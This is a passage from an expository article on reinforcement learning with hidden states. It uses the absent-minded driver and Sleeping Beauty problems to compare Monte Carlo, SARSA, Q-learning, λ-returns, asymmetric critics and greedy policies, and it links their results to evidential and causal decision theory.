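Learning online is not enough for an agent without memory, however. Schulte and Poupart count a replay buffer of the agent's own past experience as online data, but their proof lets the agent use a belief built from its whole history, which the driver lacks. The replay buffer described earlier mixes trips by a driver who tossed a coin at each exit with trips by one who always continued. A third of the departures in it were at the second exit, so the average payoff from leaving is 4/3. But 1,500 of the 3,500 arrivals were at the second exit,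 so a driver made to leave at a randomly chosen arrival would earn 4 × 1,500/3,500 on average, or about 1.71.

The hidden common cause is which version of the policy was driving. The driver who always continued reached the second exit more often but never left, so none of his arrivals count toward the value of leaving. A learner that remembered passing the first exit would not have this problem. Something outside the road could also link the driver's choice to his payoff, such as a predictor who sets the payoffs after forecasting that choice.

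### One choice for the whole trip

Now let the training program choose a way of driving once per trip. Before each departure it draws a continuation probability q. The driver uses q at both exits, still with a fresh draw at each, and the learner records the payoff under q. The average payoff recorded under q is

4q − 3q²,

which is the score that EDT gives with double-halfer credence, and the expected payoff the driver worked out in the bar. It is highest at q = 2/3.

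This learner follows EDT if the decision is made at an exit, because using q there always goes with using q at the other exit. The same average is causal if the decision is made at the bar, because the program draws q before the trip, and the average measures the effect of that draw on what happens at both exits. Held exploration therefore reaches the evidential answer without mistaking correlation for causation.

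Trying an action for a whole trip differs most from drawing afresh at each exit when the change in behavior is large. Suppose the driver normally continues at every exit. If he occasionally leaves on a fresh draw, he is at the second exit half of those times, so leaving appears to be worth 2 and continuing only 1. The same reasoning tempts the driver who has no coin. If he instead tries leaving for a whole trip, he always leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

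Perkins (2002) turned this kind of test into a learning algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs based on Action Values and Stochastic Optimization*. Before each trial, the algorithm picks one observation and one action. During the trial, the agent takes that action every time it receives that observation and follows its current policy everywhere else. The algorithm then makes a single update, using the rewards that came after the observation first occurred. Earlier rewards cannot depend on the action being tested, so leaving them out doesn't affect the comparison.

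Perkins proved that a deterministic policy is greedy with respect to these values if and only if changing its action at any single observation would not improve it. The values that Q-learning and SARSA learn don't guarantee this when states are hidden. But Perkins's algorithm searches only among deterministic policies. For the driver, it would compare a value of 0 for leaving with 1 for continuing and choose to continue every time, which is the best he can do without randomizing.

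A policy can also pass Perkins's test and still be very bad. In the grid world from his experiments, the agent sees only whether the squares to its left and right are open, so there are 256 deterministic policies. Of these, 118 never reach either of the squares that end the trial early. For 17 of the 118, every policy that differs in one action also never reaches those squares, so no single change helps.

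The distinction between fresh and held choices also matters for a theorem that influenced Perkins. Pendrith and McGarity (1997), in *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games*, call a policy a learning equilibrium if it stays the same once the learner's estimates have reached their expected values. They proved that the optimal memoryless policies are learning equilibria under first-visit Monte Carlo, provided the returns are undiscounted. This is consistent with the case of the driver who counts only first visits and learns to continue every time, because the proof compares the current policy with one that chooses differently at every visit to an observation. If the driver holds a different q for a whole trip, his return from the first exit is the payoff of that trip, so 2/3 remains the best choice.

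The theorem requires undiscounted returns because the first visit can come at different times in different episodes, so discounted returns measured from the visit don't add up to the value of the policy. Perkins avoids this restriction by discounting every reward from the start of the trial.

Other methods also keep their exploration fixed for a whole episode. Evolution strategies add random noise to a policy's parameters, run complete episodes with the altered policy, and judge the change by the total return. A bandit algorithm can choose among several whole policies at the start of each episode and keep an average return for each. Both methods count an episode once, however many times the agent received the same observation in it. The noise doesn't necessarily bias the result. If a program adds noise with mean zero and variance σ² directly to p, the driver's expected payoff becomes 4p −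 3p² − 3σ², which still peaks at p = 2/3 as long as p plus the noise stays between 0 and 1.

Parameter noise combined with a table of action values gives a hybrid. The program alters the policy at the start of each episode and keeps the alteration until the end, but the learner records the results under "leave" and "continue" without recording the alteration. The alteration is therefore a hidden common cause, like the version of the policy in the replay buffer. Suppose the program varies the driver's continuation probability from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the learner counts every visit equally. The two action values tie when the average probability is about 0.69. In the extreme case, each trip uses a probability of either 0 or 1. Leaving then always earns 0 and continuing always earns 1, so the driver learns to continue every time. The same happens if his random number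 generator restarts from the same seed at each exit, because he then makes the same choice at both and never gets home.

The return from a decision leaves out any rewards received earlier in the episode. The driver is paid only at the end, so his return from either exit is the payoff of the whole trip. In Conitzer's bet, however, Sleeping Beauty gains 11 if she accepts on waking after heads and loses 10 each time she accepts after tails. If she accepts at every waking, the return is 11 from the waking after heads, −20 from the Monday after tails and −10 from the Tuesday, which excludes Monday's loss. The average over the three wakings is about −6.3, whereas EDT with thirder credence gives −9.7.

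To match EDT, the learner has to credit every waking with the episode's total reward. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* connects crediting actions with past as well as future rewards to learning to optimise the policy as a whole. If the action is drawn afresh at each waking, including past rewards makes no difference on average, because the action is unrelated to what happened at earlier wakings. Accepting then scores 3 less than declining, the same as under CDT with thirder credence.

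### Four combinations of counting and exploring

How a learner counts and how it explores are separate choices, so there are four combinations. In the table, a fresh draw means the driver uses the learner's current p at each exit, and the learner compares leaving with continuing. A held choice means the driver uses one q for the whole trip, and the learner compares values of q. The figures are the continuation probabilities at which each learner settles, with the expected payoff per trip in brackets.

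| What the learner counts | Fresh draw at each exit | One choice held for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Every visit equally | 0.667 (1.333) | 0.528 (1.275) |
| Every trip equally, split among its visits | 0.869 (1.211) | 0.667 (1.333) |

The two learners that reach the best plan store different values. With fresh draws and equal visits, both actions end up at 1.6. With held choices and equal trips, the entry for q = 2/3 ends up at 4/3, the driver's average payoff per trip.

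If the learner holds choices but counts visits, it counts the trips that reach the second exit twice. On the 400 nights of coin-tossing, the 200 trips that got past the first exit paid 500 in total. Counted twice, they add up to 1,000, which is about 1.67 for each of the 600 arrivals. The average per visit for q = 2/3 is only 1.6, so q = 1/2 looks better, although it earns less per trip. In general the average per visit is

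(8q − 6q²) / (1 + q),

which is the score that EDT gives with thirder credence and peaks at about 0.528. The trips on which the driver leaves too early have only half the influence of the others, so the learner is too willing to leave.

Counting every trip equally while making fresh draws leads to the opposite error. Departures at the first exit, which have a probability of 1 − p, again count in full, and those at the second, with a probability of p(1 − p), count half. The entry for leaving therefore settles at

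Q(leave) = 2p(1 − p) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/2] = 4p / (2 + p).

The halves cancel for continuing, as before, so the entry for continuing is still (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). The two entries are equal when 3p² + 2p − 4 = 0, which gives p ≈ 0.869.

CDT with double-halfer credence gives p = 0.743 instead, so this learner doesn't follow the textbook version of that pairing. In the textbook calculation, the driver sets his credence in being at the first exit to 1 − p/2 and uses it to score both actions. At p = 0.743 each action scores about 1.49. For the learner, the weight of a decision at the first exit depends on the action taken there. The decision counts in full if the driver leaves, because the trip then has only one decision, but it counts half if he continues, because he then makes a second. The learned value of leaving therefore gives too much weight to failures at the first exit. At p = 0.743 the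 learner values leaving at only 1.08 and continuing at 1.44, so it keeps raising p.

A training program could reproduce the textbook figure with a simulator it could rewind. It would run a trip under the current policy, randomly pick one of the exits reached on that trip, rewind to it and test an action there. The tested action could not change the weights, because they would be fixed before the test. Ordinary learners test their actions during the same trips that determine the weights.

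The table also bears on a dispute over the source of the driver's paradox. In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) argued that the paradox rests on the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty and disappears for halfers. That fits the learners that hold their choices, since counting by visit pulls them away from the best plan and counting by trip does not. With fresh draws, however, only counting by visit gives the best plan. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) makes the analysis depend on both the credence and the choice between EDT and CDT.

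### The Bayesian route to 0.53

*Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea, 2024) also reaches 0.53 in the philosophical literature, but with a different justification. It considers three histories, ending at the motel, at home and on the scary road beyond the first exit, and divides each into two time periods. This gives six possibilities, with the two periods in each history equally likely. When the driver sees an exit, he can rule out only the second period of the history in which he left at the first exit, because he would already be on the scary road. He then updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the continuation probability with the highest expected payoff.

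The calculation is the same as that of a learner which holds its choices and counts visits. Before the update, the motel has a probability of q², home q(1 − q) and the scary road 1 − q. Seeing an exit removes half of the probability of the scary road and none of the other two. The total that remains is (1 + q)/2, so the expected payoff is

[q² + 4q(1 − q)] / [(1 + q)/2] = (8q − 6q²) / (1 + q).

This is the average per visit from above. Starting from the original probabilities, removing one of two equal periods halves the scary road's weight relative to the other histories. Counting visits also halves it, because that history contains one exit instead of two.

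Milano and Perea note that their answer agrees with EDT combined with thirder credence, but they hold that it doesn't depend on accepting EDT. But their calculation varies q in the credences and at both exits together, as if the driver's current choice also settled his choice at the other exit. Their update gives him the thirder's credence of 1/(1 + q) in being at the first exit. If he kept that credence and his choice at the other exit fixed while comparing leaving with continuing, he would arrive at q = 2/3.

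They defend their solution by showing that only a driver who updates this way avoids accepting a set of bets that guarantees him a loss. The argument follows CDT in having him judge a bet offered at an exit by its own payoff, because he has no control over whether he takes it at the other exit. It therefore supports the thirder credence, but not choosing q as though it applied to both exits.

Conitzer points out that a thirder who follows EDT can be exploited, so the same credence would expose the driver to a certain loss if he treated bets the way he treats q. Suppose that on Sunday we offer Beauty a bet that pays 10 on heads and costs 7 on tails. She accepts, since it is worth 1.5 on average. At each waking we offer her another bet, which costs 11 on heads and pays 3 on tails. If she is a thirder who follows EDT, she expects to accept on both days after tails, for a total of 6. She therefore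 values accepting at 1/3 × (−11) + 2/3 × 6 = 1/3 and takes the bet. Over all the bets, she loses 1 whichever way the coin lands.

A learner would also learn to accept the waking bet if it kept one choice for the whole episode, credited every waking with the episode's total and counted all wakings equally. The two kinds of learner that reach 2/3 in the driver's problem would decline the bet. For the one that draws a new choice at each waking and counts all wakings equally, accepting scores 5/3 less than declining. For the one that keeps its choice throughout an episode and counts all episodes equally, accepting loses 2.5 on average.

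## How does bootstrapping change what Q-learning and SARSA compute?

Bootstrapping distorts the value of what comes next but leaves the learner's credence about its current location unchanged. SARSA and Q-learning use a stored value for the next observation instead of waiting for the return that actually follows. If several states share that observation, the stored value is an average over all of them. For the driver, one-step SARSA moves the policy at which the expected update is zero from p = 2/3 to p = 1/3, which lowers his expected payoff from 4/3 to 1.

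### Averaging twice

The simplest bootstrapping rule is TD(0), where TD stands for temporal difference. It keeps one value per observation and after each step moves V(o) toward r + γV(o′). Singh and colleagues proved that under a fixed policy with hidden states, TD(0) converges to the solution of

V(o) = Σₛ P(s | o) [R(s) + γ Σₒ′ P(o′ | s) V(o′)].

R(s) is the average reward in state s, and P(o′ | s) is the probability that the agent observes o′ next. For Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy that keeps trying every action, the corresponding equation is

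Q(o, a) = Σₛ P(s | o, a) [R(s, a) + γ Σₒ′ P(o′ | s, a) max Q(o′, a′)],

with the maximum over the next actions a′. SARSA's equation has the policy's average over a′ in place of the maximum. The proofs assume that the step sizes never increase and that the environment keeps returning to all its states, as the driver's road does if he makes the trip every night.

Singh and colleagues define an observation's value as an average over the states the agent might be in now, weighted by the thirder credences. The equations above take this average and then a second one, because V(o′) is itself an average over every state that produces the observation o′. V(o′) is the same whichever state s the agent has just left, so the second average doesn't use what s implies about the next state.

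An example credited to Richard Sutton shows the effect. Two situations that the agent can tell apart both lead, without reward, to the same observation. After the first situation, the agent always goes on to collect a reward of 2, and after the second it always collects nothing. TD(0) gives the two situations equal values because the same observation follows both. Monte Carlo evaluation gives them different values because it uses the reward the agent eventually collected.

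Because of this second average, bootstrapping rules no longer match CDT. They use the same credences, but they replace U(s, a), the true expected payoff of taking a in s, with a value computed as if the next state were drawn afresh from all the states that look the same to the agent. The result is the correct value of an action in a different environment, which Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) call the effective MDP in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment in which the current state is all the agent needs to predict what follows. Kara builds a similar object for more general processes and calls it the stationary regime MDP.

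In the driver's effective MDP, the road has no fixed number of exits. Each exit he meets is of the first kind with probability 1/(1 + p) and otherwise of the second, regardless of which exits came before. If he continues past one of the first kind, he meets another exit. He could pass five exits of the first kind in a row, which cannot happen on the real road.

### The driver under SARSA

Leaving ends the trip, so there is nothing to bootstrap, and SARSA's entry for it matches the Monte Carlo one:

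Q(leave) = 4p / (1 + p).

Continuing at the second exit pays 1. Continuing at the first brings the driver to the second, which is really worth 4 − 3p to him. SARSA instead uses the average value of being at an exit, V(exit) = pQ(continue) + (1 − p)Q(leave). Its entry for continuing therefore satisfies

Q(continue) = [V(exit) + p × 1] / (1 + p),

which gives Q(continue) = (5p − 3p²)/(1 + p). The advantage of continuing over leaving is

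Q(continue) − Q(leave) = p(1 − 3p) / (1 + p).

This expression is positive below p = 1/3 and negative above it, so a learner that gradually shifts probability toward the better action settles at p = 1/3. It is also zero at p = 0, where the driver never reaches the second exit, but any small amount of exploration moves the learner away from that point.

At the optimal p = 2/3, Monte Carlo evaluation values both actions at 1.6, but SARSA values continuing at only 1.2. SARSA's value is lower because it bootstraps from an estimate of 4/3 for reaching the second exit, which is actually worth 2.

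The resting point has a simple explanation. When the two actions have equal values, V(exit) has that value too. According to the stored values, passing the first exit then takes the driver to a place worth exactly as much as the one he has left, so it neither gains nor loses anything. Only the motel can make a difference, and the actions tie when leaving is worth the same as the motel, which is 1. (With these payoffs, 1/3 is also the plan that tempted the driver in the original paradox, but that is a coincidence.)

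The resulting loss can be very large. If getting home is worth A instead of 4, with A greater than 2, SARSA settles at p = 1/(A − 1), and the driver earns exactly 1 per trip however large A is. When A = 100, the best plan is to continue about half the time, which earns about 25. SARSA's driver leaves at 98 of every 99 exits and earns 1, the same as he would by always driving on to the motel.

Oddly, SARSA is right about how well the driver is doing overall. Its value for being at an exit works out as

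V(exit) = 4p − 3p²,

which is exactly his expected payoff per trip, while the Monte Carlo average per visit is higher. The effective MDP keeps both the average reward per visit and the average number of visits per trip, so it also keeps their product. If a program ran TD(0) separately for several fixed values of p and compared the results, it would correctly choose 2/3. The error appears only when the learner uses the values to compare actions within one policy.

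Q-learning has the same tipping point, but in the behaviour policy's probability of continuing, b. If b is below 1/3, Q-learning values continuing at 1 and leaving at less than 1. If b is above 1/3, it values leaving more than continuing. With a fair coin, leaving settles at 4/3 and continuing at 11/9, so a greedy driver would leave at the first exit and earn nothing. Monte Carlo evaluation on the same trips also values leaving at 4/3, but it values continuing at 2.

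### Looking further ahead

Between SARSA and Monte Carlo evaluation lies a family of methods with an adjustable parameter λ, from 0 to 1. They move each entry toward a λ-return,

G(λ) = r + γ[(1 − λ)Q(o′, a′) + λG′(λ)],

where G′(λ) is the λ-return from the next step. With λ = 0 this is the one-step SARSA target, and with λ = 1 it is the full return. Intermediate values mix the stored estimate with what actually happened.

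For the driver, only continuing at the first exit changes. Its average target becomes (1 − λ)V(exit) + λ(4 − 3p), so a share λ of it is now correct. Setting the two action values equal gives

3(1 + λ)p² + (3λ − 1)p − 4λ = 0.

| λ | Resting p | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.470 | 1.217 |
| 0.25 | 0.551 | 1.293 |
| 0.5 | 0.613 | 1.325 |
| 0.9 | 0.659 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.333 |

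The driver never makes more than two decisions per trip, so most of the loss disappears by λ = 0.5, and bootstrapping only after two real steps would remove it completely. When a hidden fact matters for longer, the learner has to use more real steps before bootstrapping.

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling found that SARSA worked best on the larger versions of their main test task with λ = 1, which makes it a Monte Carlo method without bootstrapping. In this task, a cart shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot sense whether it is loaded. The agent has one bit of external memory, which it can set or clear as an action, and must learn what to use it for. They point out that with aliased observations there may be no set of values that satisfies the equations linking one step to the next, and Monte Carlo methods don't try to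 satisfy them.

Peshkin and colleagues then added a second loading point where the cart is punished for loading. Even with full returns (λ = 1), SARSA no longer settled reliably on a good policy, while a policy-gradient method related to REINFORCE did. Peshkin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods update after exploration leads the cart to the wrong loading point. SARSA lowers the value of every action on the way there, whereas the policy-gradient method adjusts unlikely actions more than likely ones, so it mainly penalizes the exploratory mistake.

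Bootstrapping also has practical advantages, because full returns are noisy and a task that never ends has no final return to wait for. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), which studies agents that learn to manage their own memory, notes that Monte Carlo estimates make convergence much easier to guarantee when memory is limited, and that recent work on reasoning in language models has used them successfully. But it adds that these estimates require an unmanageable number of steps in large continuing environments.

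### When learning misses a good policy

The driver loses payoff in two ways. He would earn 4 if he could tell the exits apart, but because he can't, the best memoryless policy earns only 4/3. Learning with SARSA reduces this further, to 1. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) measures the same two losses in a continuous control problem and finds that the loss from learning can be much larger than the loss from limited observation.

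In Gözel's problem, an agent tries to keep a quantity v close to zero while a hidden quantity z pushes it around, much as a boat's crew might hold position against a current they can't measure. The equations are

dv = (z + u) dt and dz = (−γz − cv) dt + σ dW,

where u is the agent's control and dW is random noise. (Here γ is the rate at which the hidden push fades, not the discount factor.) The agent observes v every 0.05 units of time, and its cost per unit of time is v² + u². Since the system is linear and the cost quadratic, Gözel can calculate both losses exactly.

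The agent's policy is u = −kv plus some exploration noise, where the gain k sets how hard the agent pushes back. The best gain is 1.649, which gives a loss of 0.2196. An ideal controller that uses the whole history of v to estimate z has a loss of 0.1989, so the best memoryless policy's loss is only 10.4% higher.

The learner is an actor-critic, a common two-part design. The critic estimates values, here with TD(0), and the actor adjusts the policy to improve it according to those estimates. The critic can represent any quadratic function of v, which is the correct form, so approximation adds no error. Yet the actor's expected update is zero only at a gain of 24.79, fifteen times the best gain. The policy with that gain has a cost of 0.2964, 35% higher than that of the best memoryless policy.

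The critic goes wrong because it has no way to account for z. Once the system settles down, the hidden push puts back, on average, almost exactly the movement that the control takes out. From v alone, the agent's control seems to do very little, since a large v now usually means a large v at the next step. The critic therefore treats large values of v as far more costly than they are. In its fitted value function, the coefficient on v² is

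0.05 × (1 + k²)M² / (M² − βX²),

where M is the average of v², X is the average product of v and its next observed value, and β is the discount per step, which is close to 1. Because X is nearly as large as M, the denominator is close to zero. At the best gain the coefficient comes out at 16.7, against a true value of 1.11. The actor responds to the exaggerated cost by pushing back harder. It stops only when the cost of the control itself balances the error, by which point the agent is spending nearly all its effort cancelling the hidden push.

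Gözel also ran the algorithm, since the calculation covers only its average behaviour. All six runs started at the best gain and moved away from it, reaching about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps. When the critic had access to z as well as v, the expected update at the best gain was zero, as it should be.

Increasing λ removes the loss, but almost all of the improvement happens within a narrow range. At λ = 0.9, the resting policy still does about 33% worse than the best memoryless one. The loss has hardly changed at λ = 0.95, which practitioners generally regard as a cautious setting. It falls to half its original size at about λ = 0.985 and to about 1% at λ = 0.99.

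Where this range falls depends on how long the hidden push lasts. In Gözel's standard case, the push takes about 20 steps to fade substantially. With λ = 0.95, the algorithm looks ahead about 19 steps on average before relying on the critic, and with λ = 0.99 it looks ahead about 80. Across a range of settings, the loss halves when the lookahead is roughly 2 to 3.5 times as long as the hidden push, which Gözel treats as a rule of thumb. At λ = 0.97, the calculation gives a loss of 29.6% in the standard case but only 3.9% if the push fades twice as fast, so no value of λ is safe in every environment. Gözel has not yet tested that last prediction with a neural network.

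### Past observations did not help

One remedy is to give the agent memory. Gözel tested this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, using neural networks for both the actor and the critic. Some agents received only the current v, and others received the last 32 values, which contain enough information to estimate z. Gözel ran each configuration five times, for 10 million steps per run.

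| λ | Median cost, current observation only | Median cost, last 32 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| 0.99 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

Changing λ made a large difference, while adding observations made little. No agent did better than the best memoryless policy, although the agents with 32 observations had enough information to do so. Evidently, a network given its history won't necessarily learn to use it.

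Gözel had suspected instead that the agents failed at λ = 0.9 because they stopped exploring late in training. She wrote down a prediction that agents with a fixed amount of exploration noise would keep the good policy, along with rules for judging the outcome. The prediction failed. None of the five runs with λ = 0.9 kept the good policy, while four of the five with λ = 0.99 did. Varying the noise over two orders of magnitude revealed no threshold either. The public code is a single snapshot, so outsiders cannot confirm that she recorded the predictions first, but since both failed, there is little reason to suspect that she fitted them to the results.

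The paper does not prove that the learner converges to the calculated resting point, and at λ = 0.9 the neural networks ended with higher costs than calculated. In three of the five runs with fixed noise at that setting, the gain rose, became unstable and then fell to about zero, which the theory doesn't explain. The formula for the resting point assumes that the hidden push has a normal distribution. When the push had the same strength and persistence but a different distribution, the resting gain ranged from about 9 to 30, although the cost stayed within 7% of 0.3.

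The evidence about memory is weaker than the evidence about λ. It comes from one family of environments, one algorithm and one implementation. An earlier implementation by Gözel, trained for 4 million steps, did reach the best memoryless policy at λ = 0.9 when given past observations, and she has not found out why the results differ. She did not test recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step instead of receiving a fixed window of observations.

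### Detecting aliasing from two estimates

The disagreement between bootstrapped and Monte Carlo values can itself be useful, because it can reveal aliasing to a learner that never sees the hidden states. In an ordinary MDP, every λ leads to the same values. Allen and colleagues therefore define the λ-discrepancy as the size of the difference between the action values learned with two different settings,

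Λ = ‖Q(λ₁) − Q(λ₂)‖,

where the bars stand for an average difference over observations and actions, such as the root mean square.

They also derive what the learner computes when λ is between 0 and 1. It learns as if, after each step, the environment kept the true hidden state with probability λ and otherwise redrew it from the states that look the same to the learner. At λ = 0 the environment always redraws the state, which gives the effective MDP, and at λ = 1 it never does.

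For the driver, the values of leaving agree at both extremes, and the values of continuing differ by

(1 − p)(4 − 3p) / (1 + p).

At p = 2/3 the difference is 0.4. It disappears only if he always continues. He then ends up at the motel from either exit, so a value averaged over the exits is accurate for both, and he can't tell from his record that there are two.

Allen and colleagues prove that such blind spots are typically rare. If any policy in an environment produces a discrepancy, then almost every policy does, meaning that a randomly chosen policy has zero probability of being an exception. A small random change to the driver's policy of always continuing would expose the problem.

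In some environments, however, the two estimates agree under every policy even though observations are aliased. In one constructed example, an agent sees two colours in succession and then chooses between up and down at a junction. The right choice depends on whether the colours belong to the same family. Neither colour is informative without the other, so every observation has an expected return of zero and the two estimates agree, even though the agent needs memory to choose correctly. Adding one bit of memory with random update rules almost always produced a discrepancy.

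The measure can also help train an agent's memory. Allen and colleagues gave a recurrent PPO agent two critics with different values of λ and added a penalty for disagreement between them, which pushes the network to remember information that makes the two estimates agree. They tested the agent on Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two sizes of a task in which a rover samples rocks using unreliable sensors. Over 30 runs, it learned faster and ended with better results than ordinary recurrent PPO in all four tasks. In the larger rock task, the ordinary agents learned to leave immediately for a small reward and never found a better strategy.

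The theory covers converged values, but the penalty compares estimates that are still changing, so the proofs don't cover these results. The benefit still seems to come from the penalty, because agents with two critics and no penalty never performed best in the search over settings. The best settings also had one λ near 0 and the other near 1, where the theory predicts the largest discrepancy.

In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) test the method and two others on a new set of tasks. They chose tasks in which agents with more information about the state do better when everything else is roughly equal. Many older benchmarks don't meet this standard. In several simulated walking tasks, recurrent agents that saw only part of the state did better than memoryless agents that saw all of it. An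 improvement on those tasks would therefore be poor evidence that a method had dealt with aliasing.

### Critics that see the hidden state

Developers who train an agent in a simulator have access to the hidden state, so they can also give it to the critic during training and withhold it from the actor. The trained agent runs without the critic, so it doesn't need the hidden state. This design is called an asymmetric actor-critic, and researchers have used it for tasks such as controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor.

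For the driver, an asymmetric critic would keep a separate value for each exit. Continuing at the first exit would then lead to a value of 4 − 3p, which is correct, even with λ = 0. The actor still can't tell the exits apart, so its updates average over them with the usual visit weights. The average advantage of continuing is

[(4 − 3p) + p(1 − 4)] / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) / (1 + p),

the same gap as under Monte Carlo evaluation. This confirms that the harm comes from the second average. The first is still there, and the driver is as uncertain about his location as before, yet he learns the best memoryless plan.

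Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, give a more general argument. They compare upper bounds on the error of two critics. One sees only the agent's own state, such as its current observation or a summary of its past, and the other sees the environment's hidden state as well. Both bounds include terms for limited training, for imperfect approximation, and for the difference between the situations the critic samples and those it bootstraps from. The ordinary critic's bound has an extra term for aliasing,

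2/(1 − γ) × ‖E[Σₖ γᵏᵐ D(b̂ₖₘ, bₖₘ)]‖,

where γ is once again the discount factor and m is the number of real steps before the critic bootstraps. The belief b gives the probabilities of the hidden states given the full history, and b̂ gives them from the agent's state alone. D measures how far apart the two are. The term is zero if the agent's state captures everything relevant in its history. It grows with the amount of relevant history that the agent has lost, and as γ approaches 1. An asymmetric critic doesn't have this term, because the environment's state and the agent's state together are enough to predict what follows.

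Bounds of this kind cap the error but don't give its actual size, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that an asymmetric critic always does better. This bound is also loose in places. As m grows and the critic approaches full returns, the aliasing error fades, but the first term of the sum doesn't shrink. Lambrechts and colleagues add that advantages that depend on a state the actor can't observe may be harder to fit, which could offset some of the benefit. Their proof assumes a critic that is linear in fixed features and an agent with a fixed rule for summarising the past, so it doesn't extend to recurrent networks that learn what to remember.

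The critic also needs the agent's memory as an input. Lambrechts and colleagues recount that early asymmetric critics used only the hidden state, and that Baisero and Amato showed in 2022 that this can bias the policy's updates. For example, if a driver sometimes leaves himself a note after passing an exit, he may do much better at the second exit with the note than without it. A critic given only his location would have to average over the two cases.

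## What happens when a learner acts greedily on these values?

A learner that always takes the highest-valued action cannot carry out the driver's best plan, which is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit and earn 4/3 on average. It picks one action for each observation, so a greedy driver either leaves at every exit and earns 0 or continues at every exit and earns 1. The learner may also never settle on any plan.

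More accurate values don't help. Under the best plan, which is to continue with probability 2/3, Monte Carlo evaluation gives both actions a value of 1.6. A greedy rule then has to break the tie, and the equal values are compatible with any probability of continuing, not just 2/3. Even a tiny error in either value makes the driver always continue or always exit.

### How much a deterministic policy can lose

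In an environment with no hidden states, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so a learner with the right values loses nothing by acting greedily. Singh and colleagues showed in 1994 that deterministic policies can do badly when states are aliased. In their example, two states look the same to the agent, which can take action A or B. In the first state, A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the second. In the second, B gives a reward of R and moves it back. The wrong action in either state gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is.

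An agent that always chooses A collects R at most once and then loses R at every step. Always choosing B is no better. Tossing a fair coin earns 0 per step on average. With a discount factor γ above 1/2, the coin therefore beats the best deterministic policy by at least

(2γ − 1)R / (1 − γ),

which grows without limit as R increases. For R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the best deterministic return is −8 and the coin's is 0. An agent that could see the state would get 10, and one that simply alternated between A and B would get at least 8, but alternating requires remembering the last action.

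The driver's loss is also unbounded, because the best mixed plan earns more as the value of getting home rises, without limit, while the best deterministic plan still earns 1.

### Good data, bad policy

Q-learning doesn't always find even the best deterministic policy. Singh and colleagues conjectured this in a footnote, and the absent-minded driver is an example. When he explores with a fixed probability b of continuing, Q-learning favours leaving if b is above 1/3. If b is 1/2, he earns 1.25 per trip on average while he explores, but nothing once he acts greedily.

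Exploring with the best plan doesn't prevent this. When leaving has the higher value, the entry for continuing settles at

Q(continue) = [Q(leave) + b] / (1 + b) = b(5 + b) / (1 + b)².

If the driver explores with the best possible policy, continuing with probability b = 2/3, it learns a value of 1.6 for leaving and 1.36 for continuing. Acting greedily on these values, it always leaves, which is the worst policy. A driver that explores with b = 0.3 averages only 0.93 per trip in training, but it learns to always continue, which earns 1.

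### Switching without settling

Most learners explore with a policy that changes as they learn. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes the highest-valued action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. The driver continues with probability 1 − ε/2 when continuing has the higher value, and with probability ε/2 when leaving does. For ε = 0.1, Q-learning's values under these two policies would settle as follows.

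| Greedy action | Probability of continuing | Value of leaving | Value of continuing | Payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Continue | 0.95 | 1.95 | 1.49 | 1.09 |

A driver who nearly always leaves hardly ever sees the second exit, so leaving looks worthless and the learner switches to continuing. Once he nearly always continues, about half of his arrivals are at the second exit, where leaving gives a reward of 4, so the learner switches back. For any ε below 2/3, the greedy action keeps changing however long training lasts. The probability of leaving is ε/2 when continuing is greedy, which is below the tipping point of 1/3, and 1 − ε/2 when leaving is greedy, which is above it. If ε is above 2/3, both probabilities are above 1/3, and the learner settles on continuing as its greedy action.

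The switching driver earns about 1 per trip, the same as he would by always continuing. With a small constant step size, the greedy action changes as soon as one entry overtakes the other, so the two stay close together. Continuing past the first exit then moves the entry for continuing toward a number almost equal to itself, so only the motel's payoff of 1 changes it much, and both entries end up near 1. The entry for leaving can stay there only if departures pay 1 on average, and trips that end at the motel also pay 1. For ε = 0.1, continuing is the greedy action on about 90% of trips. If a programmer stopped training at a random moment and switched off exploration, there would be about a 10% chance of getting a driver who always leaves.

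The driver still switches back and forth with Monte Carlo values, because their tipping point of 2/3 also lies between the two probabilities in the table. Bootstrapping therefore isn't the cause of the switching. The driver earns about 1.01 per trip, although a learner that changed its policy gradually would reach 4/3 with the same values.

Gordon described this behaviour for SARSA in 1996. In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) explain that it happens because the learner fits its values to the states its current policy visits, but then chooses between actions partly on the values of states that this policy rarely or never visits.

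Young and Sutton also show that settling on one policy can be worse than switching. In one example, an agent chooses left or right and then passes through two more states. The right-hand path gives a total reward of 2 and the left-hand path gives 0. The value function assigns one shared value to the first state on the left, worth 0, and the last state on the right, worth 3. It assigns another to the first state on the right, worth 2, and the last state on the left, worth −1. If the agent goes right, it learns a value of 3 for left and 2 for right, so left looks better. If it goes left, it learns 0 for left and −1 for right, so left still looks better. The learner therefore settles on the worse path from any starting policy, even though its values are exact for every state it visits. When Young and Sutton rearranged the same rewards along the two paths, they got endless switching in one case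 and two stable policies, one good and one bad, in another.

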